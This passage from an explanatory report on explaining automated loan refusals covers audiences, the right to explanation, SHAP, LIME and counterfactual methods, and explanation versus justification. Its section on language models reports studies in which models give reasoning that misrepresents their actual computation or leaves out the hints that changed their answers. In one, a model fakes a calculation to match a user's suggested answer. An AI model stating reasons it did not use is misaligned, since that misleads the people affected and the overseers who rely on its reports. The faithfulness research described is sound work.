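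### People who act for somebody else

Lawyers, debt advisers and others who want an explanation on someone else's behalf are particularly hard to place in lists of roles. Langer and colleagues put lawyers in the same class as regulators, ethicists and politicians. Tomsett and colleagues treat the lawyers of a defendant who was refused bail as examiners when they scrutinise the decision on appeal. The ICO's three audiences don't include representatives.

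A regulator wants to know whether the lender treats applicants properly in general, whereas a lawyer acting for the applicant wants to get this refusal reversed. The lawyer owes a duty to one client and needs that client's file. Suresh and colleagues' scheme can accommodate the lawyer, because it includes contesting a decision as an objective that lawyers, judges and activists may share with the person affected.

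*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses a job applicant who relied on an intermediary to understand his test result. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test in the application. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, had the knowledge to see what a red score might mean. The father filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on his son's behalf. Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants without such a father would have complained.

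Intermediaries can also have interests of their own. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that publishing technical details of government algorithms mostly empowers AI experts from private companies, who don't answer to the public. These experts can evaluate the models for everyone else, or obscure how the models work.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The IEEE, an international engineering association, has turned a list of audiences into something that an assessor can check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, and the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* introduces the published version, IEEE 7001-2021. The draft has five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.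 For each group there is a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and each level above 0 requires a property that the system either demonstrably has or doesn't have. For the users of a robot, the levels in abbreviated form are:

1. a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances
2. an interactive visualisation or simulation of the same material
3. a function that answers "why did you just do that?"
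4. a function that answers "what would you do if...?"

The draft left level 5 undefined for this group. Accident investigators have different needs, which include a recording device at level 1 and, at level 4, a log of the reasons for the robot's main decisions.

A system gets a separate result for each group. Winfield and colleagues assess a fictional robot teddy bear, which reaches level 2 for users because it has an online visual guide as well as a manual. For the public it reaches only level 1, which it meets by announcing that it is a robot. They warn against describing a system just as "compliant", since a system qualifies as compliant if it reaches level 1 for a single group.

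The draft also covers software such as loan recommendation systems, but its groups fit these systems badly. The lender's staff are the users, while the applicant seems to belong with the public and bystanders. For that group, the levels begin with the system identifying itself as a machine and continue with warnings and information about the data it collects. This information doesn't explain to applicants why the lender refused them. Lawyers have their own group, but in the worked examples its levels concern the manufacturer's quality management, ethical risk assessment and audit trails. To find out about a particular incident, lawyers would rely on what the standard provides for investigators and users.

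The assessor checks that the robot can answer a "why" question but doesn't check whether its owner learns anything from the answer. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters sometimes struggled to foresee why a group might want transparency, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it.

### Five purposes and how to test for them

Audience and purpose are hard to tell apart because they often change together. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, imagine a semi-autonomous car that doesn't slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. The engineers need a detailed record of how the car made its decisions. But if the driver has to defend herself in court a year later, she needs the engineers' record too, because her purpose has changed even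 though her knowledge hasn't.

The purposes in these classifications mostly come down to five, and each needs its own test of success:

- Debugging is finding and repairing faults. An explanation succeeds if a developer who doesn't know about a fault can use it to find the fault, and the repair works on new cases.
- Oversight is checking that a system works properly and stepping in when it doesn't. An explanation succeeds if the overseer accepts the good outputs and stops the bad ones.
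- Planning is deciding what to do next. An explanation succeeds if a person who follows it gets the different decision it led them to expect.
- Challenge is disputing the decision. An explanation succeeds if people who received a wrong decision can find a ground for reversing it, and people who received a correct one can tell that they have no case.
- Respect for the person is treating someone as entitled to reasons. An explanation succeeds if the reasons are true, and the person receives them in a form they can understand, whether or not anything else changes.

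Debugging is the only purpose for which an explanation must lead to a better system to succeed. Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system having a property, such as fairness, and a person being able to tell whether it does. Explanations mainly help people tell. If an explanation gives an applicant proof of discrimination, it has succeeded as grounds for a challenge, even though the model is as discriminatory as before.

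A test of whether explanations improve oversight has to count good and bad outputs separately, because an explanation can make people trust both more. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation features made people over-confident in a model. If a loan officer approves more of the model's recommendations after reading explanations, that alone doesn't show whether the officer oversees it better.

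Respect is the hardest purpose to test. Suppose the applicant borrows the money from a sister and doesn't want to apply again or complain. None of the other four purposes applies, but the applicant may still reasonably want to know why the lender said no. Suresh and colleagues cite the legal scholar Zarsky for the view that respecting people's autonomy requires explaining decisions that affect them. Asking recipients whether they are satisfied would be a bad test, since a kind and well-written falsehood might satisfy them more than the truth.

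The table shows what different people would need after the refusal. A dash means that the purpose would not normally be theirs.

| Purpose | Applicant | Debt adviser | Lender's staff | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | – | – | What each feature adds to the score, over many files | – |
| Oversight | – | – | How often scores near 0.8 turn out wrong | The same, broken down by group |
| Planning | 1,200 euros a month and no default in the past year | The same | – | – |
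| Challenge | The two default entries and where they came from | The same | The same, when reviewing a complaint | The same, when handling a complaint |
| Respect | The true reasons for the refusal, in plain words | – | – | – |

The applicant may need three different explanations. To challenge the refusal, the applicant and the adviser need the same information, though perhaps in different words. Respect is not one of the adviser's reasons for needing an explanation. If the lender sends its reasons only to the adviser, the applicant could win the case without ever hearing them.

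Some experimental evidence suggests that an explanation's purpose matters even when the audience stays the same. In the interviews by Xuan and colleagues described earlier, the same people needed different explanations for different questions about one credit score. However, they answered on behalf of an invented applicant, so none of them had a loan at stake.

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies of explainability. According to an earlier review they summarise, the questionnaires in such studies ask mainly about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Good ratings on these would not show that an applicant got a loan the next time or that an overseer caught an error. Other studies measure how well people perform a task, which is closer to the tests above. Zhang and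 colleagues also cite a study in which people's background in AI shaped how they perceived AI explanations.

### The UK regulator's six types

The ICO sorts explanations by content and then lists the purposes that each type can serve. For the refused loan, its six types would contain roughly the following:

- The rationale explanation gives the reasons that led to the refusal.
- The responsibility explanation names who developed and manages the model, and whom to contact for a human review.
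- The data explanation states which records about the applicant the lender used, and what data the developers used to train and test the model.
- The fairness explanation describes what the lender did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this applicant equitably.
- The safety and performance explanation covers the steps it took to make the model accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- The impact explanation covers how it has considered and monitored the effects of its decisions on the applicant and on society.

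Each type of explanation has a process-based part, about how the organisation designed and ran the system, and an outcome-based part, about the particular decision. In the data explanation, for example, the process-based part would describe how the lender checked the quality of its training records, and the outcome-based part would list the two defaults and their source.

The six types don't match the five purposes one to one. The ICO gives challenging a decision as a purpose of the rationale, data, fairness and responsibility explanations. An applicant who suspects a mistake may need all four: the reasoning, the entries in the file, a comparison with similar applicants and someone to write to.

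In *Task 6*, on presenting explanations, the ICO advises organisations not to send everything at once. To prevent overload, they should put the most important types of explanation in a first layer and the rest in a second or third, for instance behind a link. What to put first depends on the sector, the impact of the decision, the data, the urgency and what the audience is likely to know. These layers describe the order of presentation and are separate from the three layers of content (technical explanation, justification and grounds for contesting), any of which could come first.

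The advice also covers timing. An organisation can give process-based explanations before it makes a decision, along with some facts about the case, such as who is responsible for the decision. Explanations of the reasons for a particular result and of its fairness mostly have to wait until afterwards. Loans are a partial exception, because some lenders can simulate the result and tell applicants in advance which factors will matter. The ICO also wants people to be able to discuss the decision with a competent human, and it regards the first layer as the start of that conversation.

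Giving information in stages is sensible, but it lets the organisation choose what people see first. Suppose a lender opens with advice on raising income and puts the file entries behind two links. An applicant whose file wrongly lists someone else's default may take the advice and never look at the entries. The lender could avoid this by asking at the start whether the applicant wants to reapply, query the decision or just understand it.

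The ICO has added a notice about the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to its guidance on the six types of explanation. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its data protection provisions are now in force. The guidance still includes the six types and still refers to Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR, so an organisation that relies on it for the legal position should also check the Act.

### What affected persons are owed

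Whatever the law requires, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether people affected by a decision have a moral right to an explanation. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas give three reasons for wanting one. An explanation respects people's autonomy and dignity, it can teach them how to get a different result, and it lets them debate whether the rules behind the decision are justifiable. These reasons match three of the five purposes: respect, planning and challenge. Selbst and Barocas doubt that describing a model is enough for challenge, because people may also need to know why the developers built the model as they did to judge whether its rules are justifiable.

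Good reasons for wanting something don't yet make it a right. Vredenburgh tries to close that gap with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent their interests to decision makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them and getting mistakes corrected.
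2. This interest carries great weight where an institution has power over people's prospects and they can't realistically avoid it.
3. Opaque decisions threaten the interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to them.

In one of Vredenburgh's cases, the Washington, D.C., school system used a model's ratings to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the ratings. Without an explanation, those who were dismissed couldn't properly dispute the decision, and those who remained couldn't learn from the dismissals how to avoid their own.

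Kyle Behm's case poses a problem for the third step, because he was able to complain after learning only that his score was red, without ever receiving an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people can't see what such evidence means. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over a credit score probably doesn't know that the employer was using the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor sign. To dispute the rule, they need to know the reason behind it.

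In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that no such right exists in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. They consider explanations of single bureaucratic decisions, explanations of whole automated systems, and a right derived from public reason, the idea that those in power owe citizens reasons that all could accept. They argue that in each version the explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. They also accuse defenders of the right of demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies elsewhere. This doesn't apply to Vredenburgh, whose argument covers any institution of the relevant kind, whether or not it uses algorithms.

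The disagreement is largely about the third step, and part of it is empirical. If audits and free legal help would catch most of the wrong decisions that explanations would catch, Karlan and Kugelberg have the better case on correcting mistakes. The Finnish refusal described earlier gives them some support, because an investigation exposed the discrimination after the company had declined to explain its decision. But somebody has to suspect a problem before anyone investigates, and audits do little for a person who is trying to plan. Audits also wouldn't satisfy a claim that respect requires giving people reasons, because that claim doesn't depend on how many errors get caught.

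The other dispute is about how to weigh costs. Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost and regard explanations as socially useful only when the total benefits exceed the total costs. Vredenburgh considers a cost tolerable if one can justify it to each person who bears it. Many small savings for a lender's customers could outweigh one applicant's serious need more easily under the first standard than under the second.

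Choosing the level of detail also poses a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, while a detailed one may be useless without an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would cost decision makers too much. Vredenburgh argues that people are owed a high-level description of the rules, from the decision maker or from experts who help for free. Such a description can be enough to reveal an error. For example, an Australian government algorithm looked for welfare fraud by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights. Anyone who had worked for only part of the year could see from that rule why it might wrongly accuse them.

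The applicant would also be owed a causal explanation, though not the 1,200-euro answer. Vredenburgh means general facts about how people can bring about the outcomes that the rules reward, such as what helps borrowers repay. People who act on these facts become safer borrowers rather than merely improving the figures that the lender measures. However, someone on 900 euros a month who wants to know what this lender will accept next year may find such facts too vague.

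Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, accept the interest in self-advocacy but deny that it can support a general right to explanation on its own. When people are owed full explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust. Explanations that serve self-advocacy must be true and open to independent checking. They argue that these demands conflict with accuracy when the right criteria have to be discovered during the decision process, so requiring full explanations would make those decisions worse. Choosing someone for a job that nobody has done before seems to be such a decision. A consumer loan is a less clear case, since a lender can write down its criteria, although using only those may lose some accuracy.

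Vredenburgh would let the lender keep the complex model and explain it with simpler rules that are approximately true of it. This preserves the model's accuracy, but an approximate rule can be wrong about the person asking for the explanation. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful to people who act on them.

Pamuk worries instead that an explanation can give the explainer power over the recipient. Someone who receives a counterfactual must take it on authority, and whoever selected it has shaped their options. If a child protection agency tells parents what they must change to get their child back, the parents have little choice but to comply, even if the advice makes no sense to them. The stakes are lower with a loan, but the lender still chooses whether to mention the applicant's income or something else. Pamuk would rather have governments justify whole systems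 to the public, so that citizens can challenge them together. This adds the public as an audience, which most of the role lists leave out, but it would not tell this applicant what is in the file.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends against uses in which AI largely replaces decision-making and people only check the outputs. It accepts even an opaque system in a supporting role, as long as people can explain the decision itself. A lender could then keep its opaque model if a loan officer weighed the case and gave their own reasons. But if the officer refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, those reasons add nothing to the score, and the applicant is back to asking how the model arrived at 0.8.

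## What can explanation methods reveal about how a system reached its output?

The lender's model returned 0.8 for this applicant. If the model is a black box, nobody can tell why by reading its internal numbers, but an engineer can change the application, run the model again and see what happens to the score. SHAP, LIME, counterfactual search and Anchors all work this way. They differ in which changed applications they try and how they summarise the results, so they can explain the same score differently.

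### SHAP on the refused loan

SHAP takes in the model, the applicant's file and a sample of other applicants, called the background set. It returns one number per feature. These numbers plus the model's average output for the background set add up to the applicant's score.

To find out what the low income contributed, one would like to see the model's output without it. But the model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP puts in the incomes of the background applicants, one after another, and averages the scores. Write v(S) for the average output when the features in the set S have this applicant's values and the rest come from the background set. With nothing fixed, v is 0.4, and with everything fixed it is 0.8. Tajouri and colleagues give only the final contributions, but suppose the other combinations came out like this:

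| Features fixed at this applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| Income | 0.5 |
| Defaults | 0.6 |
| Job | 0.3 |
| Income and defaults | 0.9 |
| Income and job | 0.4 |
| Defaults and job | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.8 |

The effect of the defaults depends on what else is fixed. On their own they raise the average from 0.4 to 0.6, but once the low income is fixed they raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. SHAP combines these effects with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, in a paper on games with many players. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give a version equivalent to this:

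φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the contribution of feature i.
- d is the number of features, here three.
- S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is its size. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S with i) − v(S) is the change in the average output when feature i is fixed as well.
- The fraction is a weight. If one fixed the features one at a time in a random order, it would be the chance that exactly the features in S came before i. The sign ! means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

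For the defaults, S can be empty, the job alone, the income alone, or both:

⅓ × 0.2 + ⅙ × 0.2 + ⅙ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.3

The same calculation gives +0.2 for the income and −0.1 for the stable job, as in the lender's breakdown.

The 0.3 is therefore an average of effects that range from 0.2 to 0.4. In this example, a low income and defaults together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits the extra increase equally between them. The applicant can't see this from the breakdown. If other people's default records replaced the applicant's, the average score would be 0.4, not the 0.5 left after subtracting 0.3.

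The threshold does not appear in the calculation, so the breakdown can't show who chose it or why. The breakdown would be the same if the lender approved everyone below 0.9.

Someone also has to choose the background set. If it contained only people whose loans the lender had approved, the average might be 0.2, and the contributions would add up to 0.6 instead of 0.4. Hwang and colleagues call this choice a modelling decision because changing the background set changes the quantity SHAP estimates.

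A small contribution can also mislead. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a credit model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. A previous default ranked 16th out of 17 inputs by SHAP value. The lender's own grade for the loan ranked second, and Pratama and Tseng say this grade already reflects the applicant's credit history. A refusal letter based on these values would describe the model accurately but mislead the applicant about the decision, because it would leave out past defaults.

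### LIME, counterfactual search and Anchors

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, describes how the score behaves close to one applicant. It has four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the application, for example with a somewhat higher income or one default fewer.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight, exp(−‖z − x‖² ÷ σ²), which shrinks as z gets further from the real application x. The number σ controls how quickly it shrinks.
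4. Fit a simple formula g to the model's scores f, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The best g is the one that minimises Σ weight × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the output, a simple formula, with another applicant, aged 30, who has an income of 1,000, two recent defaults and a poor credit history. Their formula is 0.7 × defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age. It makes sense only if the features are first put on a common scale, since the raw figures would give a score of −292.6. It also leaves out the poor credit history. The formula only approximates the model, and the approximation may be poor for applicants who are very different from this one.

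A counterfactual search starts from the outcome. It takes the application x, the result the person wanted, a measure of distance between applications, and usually a list of features that may change. It then looks for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to x and scores 0.5 or less. For this applicant, it might return an application with 1,200 euros a month and no default in the past year.

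The distance measure strongly affects which counterfactual the search returns. Somebody has to decide whether earning 300 euros more is a bigger change than having one default fewer. If the measure counts only how many features change, the search may return one very large rise in income rather than two modest changes. One well-known program, DiCE, returns several counterfactuals at once. Sovrano and colleagues note that it starts from random points and may return different counterfactuals on the next run.

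Anchors produces a rule that is enough to determine the result, building it from the applicant's own values one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, the program generates altered applications that satisfy the rule but vary in every other respect, and counts how many the model would still refuse. It uses most of its runs to test the most promising candidates. It stops when the share of refusals, called the rule's precision, is above a chosen level such as 95%. The rule might be "if there are two recent defaults and the income is below 1,000 euros, the lender refuses".

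An anchor shows the applicant which changes would be useless. If the rule above is right, a steadier job would almost never help while the income and defaults stay the same. The applicant needs the counterfactual to find out how much income would be enough.

### Faithfulness, stability and sparsity

People who compare these methods look mainly at faithfulness, stability and sparsity. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model did. One way to test this is to change a feature that the explanation treats as unimportant and see whether the output changes. A method is stable if it gives similar explanations to similar applicants, and the same explanation to the same applicant when run again. An explanation is sparse if it mentions few features.

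A sparse explanation is easier to read but leaves things out. "Two recent defaults" is a sparse explanation of the 0.8, but it covers only half of the total contribution, ignoring signs (0.3 out of 0.6). In Pratama and Tseng's model, the four largest contributions made up 72.3% of the total for an average applicant. For the median applicant, it took six inputs to reach 80%.

Two faithful methods can disagree. Suppose the lender's model gives the same score for any income below 1,100 euros and a lower score above that. Small changes around 900 euros don't affect the score, so LIME gives income a weight close to zero. SHAP compares 900 euros with the incomes of the background applicants, most of whom earn more, and gives income a value of +0.2. Both numbers are correct for the comparisons they are based on, but an applicant who saw only the LIME result would probably conclude that income didn't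 matter.

Pratama and Tseng compared how SHAP and LIME ranked the inputs to their model. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but only one of the top three. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. For the eight shared inputs, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few inputs. Pratama and Tseng computed SHAP for 100 applicants but LIME for only 50, so some of the difference in rankings may come from the different samples.

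SHAP can also give different explanations of the same output when it is run again. With d features, the formula needs 2^(d−1) sets for each feature, which is four for three features but 65,536 for seventeen. Software therefore usually tries a sample of the sets and fills in the features missing from each set with values from a small background sample. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each person, with 100 background records each time, and left the model unchanged. For one loan applicant whom a model classed as a bad risk with high confidence, the top three features in one run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

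That applicant is an extreme case. In the same German dataset, with the same type of neural network, the leading feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs. But in a larger dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same person gave different leading features 42.9% of the time. A more sophisticated way of choosing the background sample reduced this to 32.0%.

The contributions changed very little between runs, but even a small change can alter the ranking of features whose contributions are nearly the same size. This matters for a lender that wants to send applicants the main reasons for a refusal, because a list of main reasons is a ranking. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary.

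Checking that explanations are stable isn't enough. Hwang and colleagues also found that replacing the background sample with a small set of typical profiles made the results much more consistent. They compared the top three features with those SHAP finds using the full background data. For a decision tree, the two lists differed by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples. This difference isn't necessarily an error, because using typical profiles changes what SHAP measures, but a lender that checked only for consistency would miss it.

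A lender can avoid estimation by using a model simple enough to read, though such a model may be less accurate. Pratama and Tseng's test data included 5,095 borrowers who had repaid their loans. Logistic regression, a standard readable model, wrongly classed 570 of them as likely defaulters, while the complex model misclassified 40. Another readable model might narrow the gap.

### What language models write about their own answers

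Some systems can produce an explanation of themselves in words. If a lender used a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to assess applications, a loan officer could ask it why it had recommended a refusal. Many of these models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

A model's fluent explanation is not by itself evidence of how the model reached its answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable to people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, so their descriptions of themselves are unlikely to come from introspection.

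In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic compared a model's account of its own computation with the computation itself. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. They built a replacement that imitates the model's internal activity with 30 million components. The replacement is easier to read because many of its components represent something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which components activated which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed some of these components in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they expected from the tracing.

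Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59. Their tracing showed two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out the last digit from a stored pattern, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the tracing showed a different method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text.

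A second example is more worrying for anyone who relies on written reasoning. The researchers asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as if it had calculated this, but the tracing showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, the written reasoning matched the computation.

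These examples show that a model's stated reasons can differ from its computation, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say they chose successful cases and that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. In the cosine example, they already suspected what they would find, and they could not trace why the model paid attention to the user's answer.

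### How often the stated reasoning leaves out what mattered

An easier test doesn't require looking inside the model. Suppose a language model recommends approving a loan. The tester resubmits the application with a note that the branch manager has a bad feeling about the applicant, and the model now recommends refusal. If the model's stated reasoning mentions only the applicant's past defaults, it has left out the note that changed the answer.

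Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 publicly downloadable models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and in another, it came from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. The model's reasoning mentioned the hint's role in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not consistently higher for larger ones.

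The kind of hint mattered too. The written reasoning acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and a claim that the model itself had given that answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5%. For a lender, the closest equivalents to the professor would be a manager's opinion or a previous refusal in the file, and written reasoning seems more likely to omit these influences.

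These percentages depend on the counting method. Young's main figures come from using another language model to classify whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for keywords, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. Reasoning can mention the professor without attributing the answer to the professor's opinion. An earlier experiment, which Young summarises, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser criterion and possible updates to the model account for the difference. Quoting any of these figures as the rate at which language models omit their reasons would be unwise.

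Whether the recipient sees the model's reasoning or only its answer makes a bigger difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning that models write before answering with the answer, in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither mentioned it. A person who received only the answer would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The models were not necessarily concealing anything, because an answer to a multiple-choice question is often short. But an applicant usually receives only the decision letter, without the model's reasoning, so the omission would have the same effect on them whether or not it was deliberate.

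*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter definition of faithfulness: an explanation should mention a factor if and only if the factor changed the decision. The corresponding measure is the correlation, over many cases, between whether a factor changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it, so a model that listed every line of the file each time would get no credit. The paper uses this definition to reward a model during training.

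*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit these explanations, partly because small changes to a prompt, including a request for an explanation, can make a model perform worse. A test may therefore disturb the behaviour it is meant to measure. The hint experiments avoid some of this problem because both versions of a question use the same instructions and differ mainly in the hint. But they test only the influences that researchers thought to plant.

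*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on prompts without planted hints. In some solutions, the models took an illogical shortcut and presented it as sound reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a separate session, it flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 where people had confirmed such a shortcut. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. The evidence is thin, because the model also flagged 40 solutions where people had not confirmed one.

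### Having a language model write the letter

Few applicants can use a list of SHAP values, so several researchers propose having a language model write an explanation from the list. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) suggest this for SHAP values, decision rules and counterfactuals. The language model translates the technical explanation into plain language and answers follow-up questions, but doesn't make the decision. They illustrate the idea with refused loans, using OpenAI's GPT-4, and acknowledge that factual consistency is a challenge.

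In one of their own examples, an applicant who earns 28,000 dollars a year asks what would happen with a higher income. GPT-4 replies that at around 50,000 dollars the income might stop counting against the application. Its input contained four SHAP values and no scores for other incomes, so the figure seems to be a guess. GPT-4 also offers to run a simulation, which is what answering the question required.

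In another example, the rules are short enough to check by hand. The lender refuses anyone with a credit score below 600. It approves everyone else who earns more than 40,000 dollars or has worked for at least two years. The applicant has a score of 580 and has worked for six years, so 20 more points would guarantee approval. GPT-4 correctly advises raising the score but doesn't tell the applicant that the score is the only obstacle. It writes that a higher score would make the applicant eligible for "full evaluation" and that a stable income and long employment would also help.

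Pratama and Tseng built a system of this kind and found a worse failure. Their applicant earned $92,000, rented a home and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% risk of default. A small language model, Microsoft's phi-2, received the applicant's details and the four largest contributions to that estimate, calculated by combining SHAP and LIME. Each contribution was marked as raising or lowering the risk. The language model's explanation attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, housing and business plans. According to the contributions, age, income and the business plans had lowered the risk. The explanation did not mention the size of the loan, which had raised the risk more than anything else.

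Pratama and Tseng think that the language model fell back on common assumptions, such as that business ventures are risky. They describe a single case, so they can't say how often this happens. Phi-2 is also tiny by current standards, and a stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But fluent writing makes the remaining mistakes hard to spot, and an applicant who gets only the text has nothing to compare it with.

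They propose three automatic checks before a letter goes out:

- Every feature that the text names must be among those the language model received as reasons.
- The text must give the right direction for each one.
- The text must include the largest contribution.

If a letter fails these checks, the lender sends a standard template instead. The checks would have stopped the phi-2 text but probably not GPT-4's invented figure of 50,000 dollars, because that reply names a real feature and gets its direction right. To catch such a figure, the lender would have to run every "what if" statement through the credit model before sending the letter. Even then, the letter would be only as faithful to the model as the SHAP or LIME values behind it.

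## How does justifying a decision differ from explaining how it was made?

An applicant who receives a completely faithful account of how the model produced a score of 0.8 can still ask why such a score is a good enough reason to refuse a loan. More detail about the model won't answer that, because the question is about what the lender ought to do.

Henin and Le Métayer drew a general distinction between explanation and justification in 2022. As Tajouri and colleagues summarise it, an explanation is descriptive and intrinsic, meaning that it gives a person knowledge of what the system did without reference to anything outside it. A justification is a claim that an outcome is good. It is normative and extrinsic because it relies on a standard from outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm.

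In an example devised by Tajouri and colleagues, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant whose debts exceed 45% of their income. The lender cites its credit policy, which follows national rules on consumer credit and forbids loans above that limit. The applicant replies that a new permanent job has raised their income. The lender answers that the limit protects borrowers from debts they can't manage and has to be the same for everyone. Nothing in this exchange describes a model. Checking the lender's justification would mean asking whether the rule exists, whether it covers this case and whether it is a good rule.

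Justification and explanation can still overlap. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a definition it describes as typical of AI research, in which a justification says why a decision is a good one and "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made". For example, a lender that defends a refusal by saying it followed its own procedure is also describing what it did.

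### Does a justification need an outside norm?

Tajouri and colleagues accept the distinction but disagree with Henin and Le Métayer on two points. They think a justification does not need an external norm, and they treat it as an attempt to win the recipient's agreement through argument. The second point helps explain the first, because a lender seeking agreement may appeal to anything the applicant accepts as a reason, including the applicant's own wish to stay out of debt.

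The emphasis on agreement comes from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument succeeds when its audience accepts it after thinking it over. He also held that no argument is binding on everyone in every context.

Judging a justification by whether its recipient agrees with it is risky, because applicants may reject a good one out of disappointment or accept a bad one out of trust. Tajouri and colleagues waver on this test. They want decisions to be justified "in the eyes of their recipients", but they count the lender's policy statement as a justification because a reasonable person could accept its reasons while disagreeing with the outcome. A survey could show whether applicants were persuaded, but not whether the lender was right to refuse them. The reasonable-person test seems better for that question.

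### Four models, applied to the loan

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished several kinds of rational action. Tajouri and colleagues derive four models from them, which differ in what makes a decision rational: sound technique, compliance with norms, sincere expression of values, or open argument. Each model can supply an explanation or a justification. For the refused loan, the eight combinations might look like this:

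| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The defaults and the low income raised the score from the average of 0.4 to 0.9, and the stable job brought it down to 0.8. | Our developers built and tested the model to accepted statistical standards, so 0.8 is a sound estimate of the risk. |
| Norm-oriented | We set the threshold at 0.5 because our lawyers read the rules on responsible lending that way. | Refusing a loan at this level of risk complies with the rules on responsible lending, whether or not we had them in mind. |
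| Expressive | Our managers worry more about losses than about turning away good customers, so they chose a low threshold. | You don't want to fall behind on your debts again, and we don't want that for you either. |
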